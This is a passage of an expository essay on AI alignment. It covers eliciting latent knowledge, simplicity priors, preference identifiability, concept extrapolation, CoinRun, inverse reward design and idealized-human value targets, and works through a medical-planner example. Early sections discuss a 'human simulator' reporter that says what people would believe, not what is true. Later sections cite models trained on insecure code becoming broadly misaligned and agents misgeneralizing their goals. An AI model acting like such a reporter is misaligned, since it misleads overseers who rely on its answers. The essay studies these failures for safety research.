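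Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reads the predictor's variables and converts them into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, for example, the translator looks for the position that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses the indirect concept map from the last section, so it reports what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe. Both fit the training answers, so selecting the translator requires some other criterion.

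A penalty on complexity may favour the translator when the predictor is small but the simulator when it is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of the world as people see it and a method of reasoning with it, so its length depends only on the human model. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but those definitions may get longer as the predictor grows. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits and the translator takes one bit for every thousand variables in the predictor. The translator is then shorter up to a billion variables and longer beyond that. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the growth with a predictor that models the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields, each further from the human idea of a person in a room. They concede that this example is unrealistic and could not continue indefinitely, but other mismatches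 might have the same effect.

Penalizing computation time works somewhat better. The simulator must do inference in the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences. But with 10¹³ variables, just looking up an answer may involve reading and combining many of them. If the training questions require only easy inferences in the human model, the simulator's computation time stays fixed while the translator's rises. Questions that are hard for people do not necessarily help, because both reporters could fail on a question about an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

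They also consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation that the predictor does before the reporter can answer. The translator should then stop as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while the simulator needs the finished video. But suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter penalized for waiting will answer "safe" at that point.

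### Counting the bits

A related argument compares the two kinds of reporter with formulas. Given observations ω and a question q, they compute

IntendedAnswer = Answer(q, φ(P′(s′ | ω))),

HumanAnswer = Answer(q, P(s | ω)).

P′(s′ | ω) is the AI's belief about its own states after the observations, φ is the concept map, and P(s | ω) is what the human would believe after the same observations. Answer takes a belief stated in human terms and returns the reply. The AI needs its own model in any case, so the comparison depends on whether φ or the human's model takes more bits to add.

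The human's model may take few extra bits to specify, because the AI's model already describes the same world. If people also learned their model by looking for simple ideas that predict everyday experience, it will have a short description under a prior that favours short descriptions. There is no similar reason to expect φ to be short. But the AI's model and φ together nearly determine the human's model, so including φ might save at least as many bits elsewhere as it adds. The argument's proponent thought it plausible that HumanAnswer is simpler but was not confident.

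Small differences in description length greatly change the prior. If HumanAnswer is 20 bits shorter, the prior makes it about a million times more probable than the alternative, even if both descriptions run to millions of bits.

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers. They count swapping the diamond for a fake as clear theft, but set aside borderline cases such as replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years. Plan B, which replaces most of an organ's tissue, may be much closer to the gradual replacement than to the swap. A translator is hard to find by simplicity even for covered states, and a perfect one could still leave plan B without a value.

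### Telling preferences from irrationality

An AI that tries to learn values from behaviour faces the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The AI sees her behaviour π and must find a pair for which p(R) = π. They assume that the AI already knows how she would act in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner. The shortest pairs may include some useless ones:

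- The planner ignores the reward and always produces π, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the one just described.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that in any reasonable language these pairs are close to the shortest possible. Every valid pair produces π, so no pair can be much shorter than π, and each of these pairs adds only a few instructions to π. Penalizing computation time does not remove the problem, because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as π.

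Their argument also applies to the true pair. If a doctor chooses treatments that help her patients, she may want them to be well and be good at achieving it, or she may want them to be ill and reliably do the opposite of what would serve her aims. The second description differs from the first by two minus signs. If the AI gives probability q to the true reward R and 1 − q to −R, the expected reward is (2q − 1)R. When the true pair is one bit shorter than the negated pair, q is 2/3 and the AI ranks all plans correctly. When it is one bit longer, q is 1/3 and the AI reverses every preference the doctor has.

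Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that a reasonable account of a person is longer than the useless pairs, because it must contain detailed information about her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a reasonable account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so behaviour alone may not determine which account is reasonable.

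Critics reply that this shows only that the reasonable account is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to describe it might be to say what people want and how they pursue it. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain this description and add something to it. The critics also think the same argument would wrongly count against using simplicity in physics. One could describe the history of the universe by an empty starting state and the law "then all these events happen", yet physicists trust simplicity to find better laws.

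The reply about length seems right, but it does not help with the reversed pair. The comparison with physics is also not very close. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, if two physical theories always make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Two accounts of a doctor can also make identical predictions, but an AI that acts on one will heal her patients, while an AI that acts on the other will harm them. *preferences as an instinctive stance* likewise distinguishes attributing preferences in order to predict people from attributing them in order to satisfy people.

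Another suggestion is to use what people say they want. But speech is also behaviour, so the AI needs some assumption about when people speak truthfully. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts that some assumptions are necessary and proposes weak ones. It assumes that a person uses the same planner for many tasks, but this is also true of a person who consistently minimizes the opposite reward. To exclude that case, it also assumes that the planner is close to optimal.

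An AI could also examine how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet at poker, either because she wants money and thinks she has the better cards, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks he has them. Her action is the same in both cases, but one version of Alice estimates the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's confident manner. To use this difference, the AI still has to know what the parts of her decision procedure stand for.

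None of these remedies lets the AI choose between U1 and U2. Even if the AI knows that the doctor is rational and honest and wants good outcomes for her patients, both functions fit that description. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a mathematical study of how far behaviour determines rewards, finds that adding assumptions about which rewards a learner tends to choose leaves its analysis largely unchanged.

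### How trained values generalize

Nobody writes a description-length prior into today's language models, but training has preferences of its own. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to explain how it could favour a simple but misaligned solution u over a complex, aligned solution v. For n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is roughly

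n · (ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) · log n,

where ℓ is a solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. Suppose u's error is higher by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 10. Bayesian inference then prefers u until there are about 117,000 examples, although v fits better.

If the two solutions fit the data equally well, more data strengthen the preference for u, the simpler one. This is consistent with the fixed odds between U1 and U2, which are single functions. The formula compares regions of similar networks, and new data rule out more of the networks near the complex solution than near the simple one. Ordinary training may not follow Bayesian inference closely, so the result describes a possible mechanism.

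Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment so far on how values spread in training, reported in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models, and trained four open language models on one value at a time. They trained the models either on 4,000 pairs of responses per value, with one response in each pair fitting the value clearly better, or on example responses to synthetic prompts. For 49 of the values, they measured how each kind of training changed a model's behaviour on all 66.

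The test used 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions, and another language model judged what the tested model did. If training makes the model act on a value more often, the score is the increase divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a rise from 60 to 80 per cent of cases scores 0.5. A decrease is divided by the starting rate, so a model that never acts on the value after training scores −1.

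Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these changes from how similar two values are. Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing (rank correlation 0.05). The best method compared the model's internal activity when it acts on each value, and its correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. No measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

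They also cite cases in which training had unwanted effects beyond the trained behaviour. Models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, and models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In another study, training on specific good traits improved behaviour across a range of tests.

The models were not trained on the scenarios in this experiment, but human concepts still cover them. People can understand every scenario and already have names for both values in it, and the models had presumably read about all these values before the experiment. So the results do not show how a model would value a state that people have no concept for. They do count against the assumption that a network will extend a value as its verbal description suggests. If the description predicts so little for familiar values, there is little reason to trust it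 for plan B.

The similarities between values were much the same in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, which bears on natural abstractions. This could reflect a shared structure in the values themselves, or it could be because the models all learned from large amounts of human writing. Either way, the finding covers values that people already distinguish, and it would be risky to extend it to distinctions that people have never made.

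### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

A planner that relies on simplicity can make an arbitrarily bad choice. Suppose only plans A and B are available, and the alternative to U1 values plan B at −1,000 instead of 0. The planner will still choose B if that alternative takes 9 more bits to describe than U1, which is about the length of one typed character. If the planner measures simplicity in the wrong language, it could be confident and wrong about every patient, and the covered patients would not reveal the error.

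The option is very competitive. It takes none of the doctors' time, and whenever U1 is short enough, it chooses plan B and gives up no organ function. Ordinary training also produces some preference for simplicity without developers asking for it, so many systems will probably handle uncovered states this way by default.

Faithfulness depends on how many exceptions the doctor's values contain and on the planner's language. In a language built on x and m, an exception to U1 lengthens the description, and one that applies only beyond m = 0.2 does not improve the fit to any covered patient. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore makes that exception less probable, even if the doctor would insist on it once she saw the case. The prior also penalises contrived exceptions, such as one for patients born on a Monday, which she would probably reject too. The planner can use it to help set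 aside extensions that nobody would hold, but not to determine whether the doctor would accept a mostly synthetic organ.

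## Keeping several extensions and acting where they agree

A preference for short descriptions can rule out absurd extensions, but several sensible ones usually remain. The planner does not have to choose between them. It can keep them all and look for a plan that is good whichever one is right:

1. Collect several value functions that fit the judgements about covered states.
2. Calculate the value of every plan under each of these candidates.
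3. Approve an uncovered plan if every candidate ranks it above the best covered plan.
4. Where the candidates disagree, choose the plan whose lowest value is highest, or ask a human the question that best separates them.

With U1, U2 and U3 as the candidates, the medical planner gets these results:

| Plan | U1 | U2 | U3 | Lowest value | Better than A under every candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
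| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |
| B | 9 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | no |
| C | 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | yes |

Plan C passes, although no doctor has judged a patient with m = 0.3. The candidates give plan C different values, and U1 ranks plan B above it, but all of them rank plan C above plan A. The planner reaches this result without assigning probabilities to the candidates, which could not have been determined from the covered patients.

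Plan B fails, and it would still fail if the planner ruled out only one candidate. Ruling out U2 would raise B's lowest value from 0 to 2.7, which is still below 6, and ruling out U3 would leave it at 0. B passes only if the planner learns that both are wrong.

The question worth asking is whether a mostly synthetic organ counts as fully as a living one. If it does, only U1 remains and the planner gains 1 point by switching from C to B; otherwise it keeps C. If the three candidates are equally probable, a perfectly reliable answer is worth a third of a point on average. That average would rise to a full point if plan A were the only alternative to B. Asking whether plan C is worth a full 8 would separate U3 from the other two candidates, but the planner would choose C either way.

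The procedure can also help when every option leads to an uncovered state, where abstention gives no guidance. Suppose one treatment leads to plan C's state and the other to an organ function of 5 with m = 0.9. The candidates assign the second state values of 5, 0 and 1.5. Each assigns a higher value to plan C's state, so the first treatment is better under all of them.

### When concepts splinter

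Stuart Armstrong has developed an account of where rival extensions come from. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer he co-wrote, illustrates it with the concept of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could soon be walking again. A police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons. People now mostly define death by the brain, and they may have to revise the definition again if somebody learns to repair brains.

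Franklin and colleagues call such a breakdown "model splintering", and they call extending the concept past it "concept extrapolation". In their view, every concept outside mathematics stands for a collection of features that usually occur together, and it splinters when they stop doing so. In covered patients, good organ function always came with mostly living tissue. Plan B separates the two, and U1 tracks the function while U2 tracks the tissue.

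Some concepts have one obvious successor and others have several. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of a car in a new colour, which is clearly still a car. But the old idea of temperature has at least two successors, the quantity physicists define and the feeling of heat or cold.

Each time an AI's model becomes more detailed, the AI should return to its original evidence to check for splintering. Suppose the medical planner learned the doctors' values while it tracked only x, settled on U1, and later began to track m. If it starts from U1, it will find nothing ambiguous about plan B, but if it goes back to the doctors' judgements, it will notice that they all concerned patients with m ≤ 0.2 and that U2 and U3 also fit them.

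### Generating rival extensions

The first step of the procedure is the hardest to automate. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built a test for it from photographs. Every smiling face in the labelled photographs had the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every other face had the word "SAD". A classifier that recognizes smiles and one that reads the words therefore fit the labels equally well. A second set of photographs had no labels, and in some of them the word and the face conflicted. The task was to produce both classifiers. The company's method was 92.5 per cent accurate when the word and the face conflicted in a tenth of the unlabelled photographs, but largely random behaviour can score 75 per cent.

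Two classifiers are enough here only because the designers had two features in mind. If k yes-or-no features always coincide in the labelled data, the data covers only two of their 2^k combinations. Each remaining combination could receive either label, so 2^(2^k − 2) classifiers fit the data. With two features, there are four such classifiers: one uses only the smile, one uses only the word, one requires both, and one accepts either. With five features, there are about a billion.

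In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes an even simpler case, in which each training image shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also separate the two classes. He says the AI can use unlabelled data to learn which features matter. If it sees many images of a zero above a one, it should treat the top and bottom digits as separate candidates.

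This is a good way to shorten the list. The medical planner could use its own forecasts as unlabelled data, because plan B's predicted outcome already combines a high x with a high m. But it works only for features the AI represents. For the mirrored dog, a detector that ignored the handedness of molecules would never generate the candidate that mattered.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al., 2022) generates candidates by training a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the labels, and training penalizes the heads if their predictions on unlabelled cases reveal much about each other. A few extra labels then determine which head to use. Lee et al. tested the method on images and text that they had altered so that a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly.

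*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) explains that diversification methods aim to include at least one hypothesis that works under new conditions. A planner that acts only where the extensions agree does not have to identify the right one, but the set must include either that extension or one that is at least as cautious about the plan in question.

### The CoinRun experiment

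Armstrong's group then tried the idea on an agent that acts, using CoinRun, the game in which an agent had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of fetching the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had found that this failure became rarer as the coin appeared in random places more often during training. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues kept the coin at the right-hand end throughout the rewarded training. Their agent then explored 50 unrewarded levels where the coin was elsewhere. A proprietary algorithm used the images the agent collected there to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

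They tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Maximizes the reward that a person selected | 71.70% |

In the group's design for the last agent, a person compares two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate reward, and chooses the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on that reward.

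The result shows that an agent can recover a goal that its training left ambiguous. But the abstract's claim that the agent used no new reward information does not fit the best agent well, because that agent relied on a person's choice between two rewards, which is new reward information. The averaging agent used none, and it still missed the coin in more than a third of levels.

The game was also an easy case for compromise, because an agent can fetch the coin and then run to the wall. The candidates conflict over plan B, and an average can hide such a conflict. A plan worth 100 under U1 and 0 under U2 and U3 would average 33 and beat plan C. Adding the logarithms of the candidates' values is safer, because the sum falls without limit as any candidate's value approaches 0.

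Armstrong and colleagues hoped that the method might scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralization. The later CoinRun study by Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor for help. The step that relies on a person may be hard to extend. A person can easily tell a picture of a coin from a picture of a wall, but an advanced AI might have to ask about two concepts that it cannot show in a picture.

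### Inverse reward design

An AI can also find candidates by asking what its designers might have meant by the reward they wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalize it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

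Their robot instead treats Alice's reward as evidence about her true reward, and assumes she chose one that works well in the environments she had in mind. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. The probability of a candidate, given what Alice wrote, is proportional to

exp(b · w·f) · P(w) / Z(w).

Here f holds the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it follows Alice's reward in training, b measures how good a designer she is, P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) is a normalizing term. If there is no lava in training, the lava entry in f is 0 whatever reward she writes, so the evidence does not change the probabilities of the different lava weights. The robot samples some candidates for w and chooses the route with the highest worst-case value across them.

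Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, followed by maps with 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It did so even when it saw only 50 raw measurements of the ground and had no feature for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer rewards for the raw measurements from routes planned with the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a linear function of the measurements.

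Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, an outcome that is given the same value under every candidate, because rewards learned from behaviour determine only the differences between outcomes. With plan A as the reference, plan B scores 3, −6 and −3.3 under the three candidates, and plan C scores 2, 2 and 1.2, so C has the best worst case. With plan B as the reference, A scores −3, 6 and 3.3, C scores −1, 8 and 4.5, and B scores 0 under all three. The planner now chooses B, although nothing about the patients has changed. It can avoid this by using a covered state as the reference, since the doctors' judgements already determine that state's value.

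The planner must also decide whether to take the worst case over a whole plan or at each step. Suppose one candidate gives a plan's first year a 9 and its second a 0, and another does the reverse. The worst case over the whole plan is 9, because both candidates give that total, but the worst cases for each year add up to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise method more robust in a preliminary test and suspected that this was because their samples were small. The stepwise method needs each bad terrain to be penalized by at least one sampled candidate, which can differ between terrains, while the whole-plan method needs a single candidate that penalizes all of them.

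Some later versions use the candidates differently. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes combining rewards designed separately for each environment, then planning with the average candidate. Planning with the average ignores the remaining uncertainty. If U1 has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the averages are about 8.2 for plan B and 8.0 for plan C, so the planner chooses B. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as one that seeks rewards with low variance across candidates. Low variance alone would favour plan A, which has the same reward under every candidate, over plan C, even though C is better under all of them.

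Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and that it cannot work well unless the candidates include a good approximation to the true reward. The medical planner could easily fail to meet this condition. Suppose its candidates are all weighted sums of x and m. Covered patients range from m = 0 to 0.2, and their value does not change with m, so the weight on m has to be 0. This leaves only U1, with no other candidate to disagree with it, so the planner chooses B. To be as cautious as the robot, the planner would need a feature such as max(0, m − 0.2), which is 0 for every covered patient, just as the lava feature was 0 in training.

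### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to an agent that is also uncertain how the world works. The agent starts with a countable set of world models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to get considerably more reward than this worst-case value, or when that value is 0.

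In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for a suitable set of world models and any event within a chosen class of complexity, one can set β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes the event before the mentor has. Designers do not have to describe the event, so the guarantee can cover failures that nobody has foreseen. It assumes that the true environment is among the models, and the exact calculation is intractable.

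The choice of β strongly affects what such an agent does. Suppose the medical planner applies the rule to value functions and adds U4, which equals x when m is at most 0.2 and 0 when m is higher. The planner assigns the four functions probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03.

| β | Candidates in use | Lowest value of B | Lowest value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | U1 | 9 | 8 | B |
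| 0.8 | U1, U2 | 0 | 8 | C |
| 0.95 | U1, U2, U3 | 0 | 7.2 | C |
| 0.98 | all four | 0 | 0 | A |

The planner chooses plan C for any β from 0.6 up to 0.97, but these limits come from probabilities that no evidence from covered patients supports. Cohen and Hutter's agent can correct its probabilities because it observes a reward at every step, but the planner never observes whether plan B was worth 9. A very high β also has drawbacks. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The guarantee also applies to good events, so at the highest setting, a patient with m = 0.3 would have to wait for a doctor to try the treatment first.

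### Agreement among trained models

Developers can also produce candidates by training several reward models on the same human comparisons from different random starting points. They then use the models' average or lowest score. A reward ensemble like this is easy to build, but its members share their data and probably a bias toward simple functions. If each of five models independently has a 95 per cent chance of learning U1, there is a 77 per cent chance that all five will give plan B a 9, even if the doctors would insist on U2. In Lee et al.'s tests where the misleading feature predicted every training label, ensembles brought no further benefit.

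Disagreement within an ensemble can also be hard to interpret. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, disagreement grew as responses became more typical, so a planner that used it as its only warning would have become more cautious at the wrong time.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) calculates what every classifier of a certain kind must predict, rather than relying on a handful of trained models. In these classifiers, a class's margin is its score minus the best rival's score, and it may change by at most L per unit of distance inside the network. Suppose L is 1 and a labelled picture of a cat has a margin of at least 2 for "cat". The margin for "dog" is then at most −2 at that picture and at most −0.5 at a distance of 1.5, so no permitted classifier can call a picture there a dog. At a distance of 3, the margin for "dog" could be as high as 1, so the method abstains unless other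 labelled pictures leave only one possible label.

In tests on two standard image collections, the method certified some unlabelled pictures from a small number of labels. Khosravani also proves that adding the certified labels to the original ones leaves the set of permitted classifiers unchanged. This supports the critics of the iteration argument, who said that further rounds add no evidence. The certificate guarantees only that the permitted classifiers agree, and they may all agree on a wrong answer if the true labels change faster than L allows.

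The Lipschitz bounds on values work the same way, but with infinitely many candidates. Choosing L replaces listing them, and plan C beats plan A under all of them if L is below 20.

### Which candidates to include

Suppose the doctors would give a 0 to any patient with m above 0.25. Plan C would then be worth 0, and the agreement of U1, U2 and U3 would have misled the planner. Their agreement was not evidence against this possibility, because nobody checked what happens at m = 0.3 when choosing them.

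Adding more candidates reduces this risk but eventually blocks every uncovered plan. As with plan B, a function can fit all the covered patients and still give plan C any value. If the set includes all such functions, some will rate plan C badly, so it can never pass. It passed with three candidates only because the set left these functions out. Choosing which extensions to include therefore requires the same kind of assumption as choosing a single extension.

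Drawing candidates at random does not remove the assumption either. If a hundred random candidates all rank C above A, the planner can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 per cent of the distribution it drew from ranks them differently. But the doctors' judgement may lie outside that distribution.

Armstrong is more hopeful that the right candidate is easy to find. In the AXRP interview, he considers an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The goal "make videos of happy people" will always fit the data best, but he expects "make people happy" to rank close behind it, since an AI with a good world model already represents the people in the videos. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved. The belief is plausible for happiness as people know it, but less reassuring about a difference that human concepts leave out.

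People could help choose the set of extensions. A doctor who cannot score plan B may still be able to name possible problems with it, such as the loss of the patient's own tissue, and each objection can become a candidate extension. She can also reject candidates she finds absurd. This uses her knowledge, whereas asking her directly for B's value might only produce a guess. However, she cannot name an objection for which she has no concept.

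### Safety, competitiveness and faithfulness

If the right extension is in the set, the chosen plan is worth at least its lowest calculated value, which is 7.2 for plan C. If it is not, the outcome could be arbitrarily bad. Acting on agreement is therefore less safe than refusing every uncovered plan when a good covered plan exists, but much safer than relying on U1 alone. Adding a candidate to the set extends the guarantee to the case where that candidate is the right one.

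The planner gives up 1 point of organ function with three candidates, and 3 points once U4 is in the set. Adding candidates need not make each decision much slower, because the planner can forecast each plan's outcome once and then apply every value function to it. Inferring the candidates can take far more computing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method had to solve planning problems during inference, which they describe as a bottleneck.

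The procedure represents unsettled judgements faithfully as long as the planner reports the whole range, from 7.2 to 8 for plan C and from 0 to 9 for plan B. The planner can also tell the doctors that U2 and U3 block plan B, so they know what they would have to decide. Its choices may still differ from what the doctors want, because under the worst-case rule a single candidate that no doctor would endorse can block a plan that all of them would want.

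## Idealizing what the human would conclude

When a planner keeps several extensions, one that no doctor would endorse can block a good plan. The planner could avoid this by idealizing the doctor, which means using the extension she would settle on if she knew more and had longer to think. An uncovered state then gets the value that this improved version of her would give it. The doctor does not need an answer today, but somebody has to define what counts as an improvement, and the planner has to predict what the improved doctor would conclude.

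### What to improve

Four kinds of improvement could each change the doctor's verdict on plan B.

| Improvement | Example for plan B | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She learns that such patients work and live without pain | Her beliefs about consequences |
| Concepts | She learns to tell apart kinds of synthetic tissue that medicine has no words for | The states she can distinguish |
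| Reasoning time | She notices that she already accepts artificial joints and heart valves | Conflicts among her judgements |
| Character | She loses a disgust at synthetic tissue that she wishes she did not feel | Her values |

Idealizing the human's information is the least controversial step. Hardly anyone would object if an AI assumed that the owner of the mirrored dog would want to know that it will starve. The most controversial step is idealizing the human's character, because the doctor's disgust might be a prejudice or part of what the doctor cares about, and we may not be able to tell which by learning more about synthetic tissue.

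New concepts can enlarge the covered region itself. Suppose the dog's owner learns that molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms. Let T_H′ be the predictions of her extended model and φ′ the map into it. The condition

φ′(T(s, a)) = T_H′(φ′(s), ω(a))

now holds for the mirrored dog, because she and the AI both predict that it will starve on ordinary food. Her old model failed this test.

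The dog's state now has a sound counterpart in its owner's model, but the counterpart is new to her and she has not yet given it a value. She can easily derive one, since she wants her dog to live. In the same way, a doctor who learns to predict everything about a nine-tenths synthetic organ can derive part of plan B's value from the patient's work, sleep and freedom from pain. The doctor still has to make a new judgement about whether it matters in itself that the organ is synthetic.

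### Ideal advisers

Philosophers used idealized people to define value long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how the act affects everyone, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person.

Peter Railton gave each person a separate adviser, who is a fully informed and rational version of that person. On his view, what is good for someone is what this adviser would want the actual person to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

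The adviser's advice is for someone else's situation, so it may differ from what she would do herself. Michael Smith, who defended a similar account of reasons for action, discussed a squash player so angry after a bad loss that he wants to hit his opponent. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player will lose his temper if he walks over, so the rational version would advise him to leave. Similarly, a flawless surgeon might choose plan B for her own patients but advise an ordinary surgeon against it.

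Smith also expected that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If he was right, it would not matter which doctor the planner idealized.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed idealizing all of humanity. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition" because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. He wanted a very advanced AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes three improvements to each individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control.

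Yudkowsky also gives an example about character, in which Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

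Yudkowsky uses three provisional measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If the improved doctor is as likely to value plan B at 0 as at 9, the spread is large.
- Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict each other. A patient who would regret plan B if he had it, and regret missing it if he did not, is muddled.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. She might agree at once, agree only after years of education, or find it incomprehensible.

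Large values of any of these should weaken a reason to do something much more than a reason to refrain from it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the improved doctor has an 80 per cent chance of valuing plan B at 9 and otherwise values it at 0, plan B's expected value is 7.2, which is higher than plan A's. But Yudkowsky's rule might still exclude plan B, especially if today's doctor could not follow the reasons. When the result is too chaotic, his AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

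When acting for a group, the AI intervenes only where people's improved wishes agree. If nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, Arbital recommends preventing extinction and leaving the toppings alone. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people may outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

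The rule for combining wishes can determine whether the result is good or catastrophic. Suppose the representatives of different wishes bargain, and a lottery gives one person complete control if they fail to agree. Suppose also that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent can then demand nearly all the resources in exchange for doing no harm. In a 2023 addition, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it rules out the lottery as a starting point. Arbital also describes the whole proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

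### Indirect normativity

Specifying an AI's values through what someone would conclude under ideal conditions is called indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a utility function:

U(w) = the rating a person would give world w if she had reflected on it ideally.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to make such a goal precise. The basic idea is to emulate a human brain on a computer, place the emulated person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopt whatever values she eventually decides on. The goal is in effect a program that would output the utility after running for an extremely long time. The AI could not run this program, so it would have to reason about the output, as mathematicians prove facts about numbers too large to write down. Christiano claimed only that the goal was "not terrible",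 meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously bring about terrible consequences, and he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

Even an AI that could acquire power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The emulated person would also live in conditions unlike any real person's, and might reach bad conclusions or ones that real people would not share.

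A later version by Christiano and colleagues replaces the single large step with many small ones. A person judges only what might happen to her over the next day, such as whether she eats and stays safe. She compares the versions of herself in the futures the AI is considering and picks the one whose decisions she most trusts. That version picks the next, and so on. The later versions gradually learn enough to judge the distant future, so today's person can defer to them on the value of things she does not understand. The AI would not need to predict these versions' opinions in detail, because it could protect people's actual deliberation until they decide.

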